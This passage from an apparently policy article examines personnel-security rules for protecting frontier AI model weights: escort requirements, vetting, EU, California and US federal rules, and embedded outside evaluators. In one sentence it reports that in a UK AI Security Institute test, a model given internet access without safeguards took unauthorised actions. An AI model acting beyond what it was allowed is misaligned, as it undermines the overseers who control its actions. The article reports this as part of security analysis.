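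But the draft's escort rule requires only that the escort have the right clearance, not that they understand the work. A custodian trained in managing encryption keys may know nothing about cooling pumps or switch firmware. When a technician connects a diagnostic device, that custodian would then be in the same position as Microsoft's escorts.

A competence requirement may still come from existing government standards. The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare, and Thiergart and colleagues expect developers to adopt most controls from those standards as well. The standards include MA-5, which requires supervisors to be technically competent. But Microsoft's programme was also subject to MA-5, so a new standard that only repeats the control could fail in the same way. Adding a sentence that requires escorts to have skills relevant to the equipment under repair would help.

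Staffing the escorts is a practical difficulty, and the rule does not specify how many people one escort may watch. Suppose 20 technicians below level 5 are working in a Red Zone at any hour. If one escort can watch four of them, five escorts have to be on duty around the clock, which takes a staff of about 25. If each technician needs a separate escort, it takes about 100.

Those 25 or 100 people would all need the level of vetting meant for custodians of the weights. A developer that tries to keep the group vetted at that level as small as possible would have to enlarge it to watch people who swap disks. It could vet escorts to the same level without giving them the right to handle weights or access to the keys. Having to fill so many posts could also lead it to hire people mainly because they can pass the vetting, as Microsoft's suppliers did.

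Offices may be an even bigger problem than data centres. Researchers who use the protected network also have to work in Red Zones, so on a literal reading a researcher at level 4 needs an escort while working at a desk. A developer would have to either raise most of its researchers to level 5 or have a few people spend the day watching the rest.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even their strictest vetting would stop a determined state. They call it the closest private companies can feasibly get to a government clearance, and they list its adequacy as an open question. Developers may need classified contracts, information from intelligence agencies or a new law. A later text by the SL5 Task Force offers two options. Under a formal partnership, the government would investigate people and decide who is suitable, which would give the strongest assurance. Without such a partnership, the industry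 would run the five sensitivity levels itself.

Developers have little time for either route. The task force wants them to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the project, thinks that without a special effort, AI will be able to automate AI research before any developer reaches level 5. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put little work into the matching physical controls, which include the escort rule.

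### What public rules add

No law requires a developer to follow the SL5 draft, and existing public rules are much less specific about people. The most detailed is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

The code's signatories promise to run background checks on employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or might reasonably gain that ability. They promise the same for people who can reach the systems that control access to the weights. The phrase "might reasonably" is useful because it covers a control-plane engineer who has never opened a checkpoint but could. The code doesn't settle whether a host's employees count as the developer's contractors, so the argument about Anthropic's footnote could arise again in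 the EU.

Each signatory must also name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. Anthropic signed the code after excluding sophisticated insiders from ASL-3, so its European commitment may be broader than its own policy was at the time. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign.

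The EU limits the use of criminal records, so a developer could keep its promise with a check that covers little more than identity, education and past jobs.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Developers must follow what they publish, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum for the protections, so a developer could meet this requirement by truthfully describing weak controls.

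SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. If a contractor copied a model and sold it, the developer might have nothing to report to California for years. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for managing the most serious risks. They generally would not cover an agency technician or an escort, who may be the first to see that a safeguard isn't working.

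Section 1513 of the US defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering workforce risks such as insiders. Developers that sell nothing to the department can ignore the framework. It could affect the department's suppliers more than SB 53 does, because the department can refuse to buy from a company that does not meet it. The framework also covers the security of the developer that supplies a model, which section 1692 does not.

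NIST's 2026 draft, SP 800-239, leaves personnel to a later document. For now, a developer that wants official American guidance on screening and escorting contractors has to adapt the general catalogue of security controls that NIST wrote for government systems.

### Outsiders who check the company

In the autumn of 2026, two developers also gave outside assessors deep access. Anthropic announced in October that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, including METR, whose assessors can publish independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

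A company uses escorts to watch outsiders, but these evaluators watch the company on the public's behalf, which affects how it can supervise them. The company has good reason to screen them, log which files they open and keep them away from raw weights, which they seldom need. But if a manager has to approve each document they request, the company chooses the evidence it is judged on. A fair arrangement might be to agree in advance on what they can open and let them publish how often the company refused their requests.

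Outside testers can also do damage accidentally, as the partner did when it left internet access on during its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave internet access to a model without its usual safeguards. The model took a series of unauthorised actions.

The other difficulty is who pays the evaluators, as it was with Kratos, the assessor that Microsoft paid. Anthropic excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company from outside reviews of its risk reports, and says that reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. It planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them.

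Embedded evaluators could provide information about contractors that no published policy contains. They could measure how many outsiders can access the weights, how often approvers refuse a request, and how many planted commands the escorts catch. But METR and the other groups specialise in testing models, so a company would have to add people who know data centres and extend the agreement to cover security. Even then, six evaluators inside Anthropic cannot see how Google or Amazon supervises the engineers who maintain the machines Anthropic rents, unless Anthropic's contracts with those hosts give the evaluators access.
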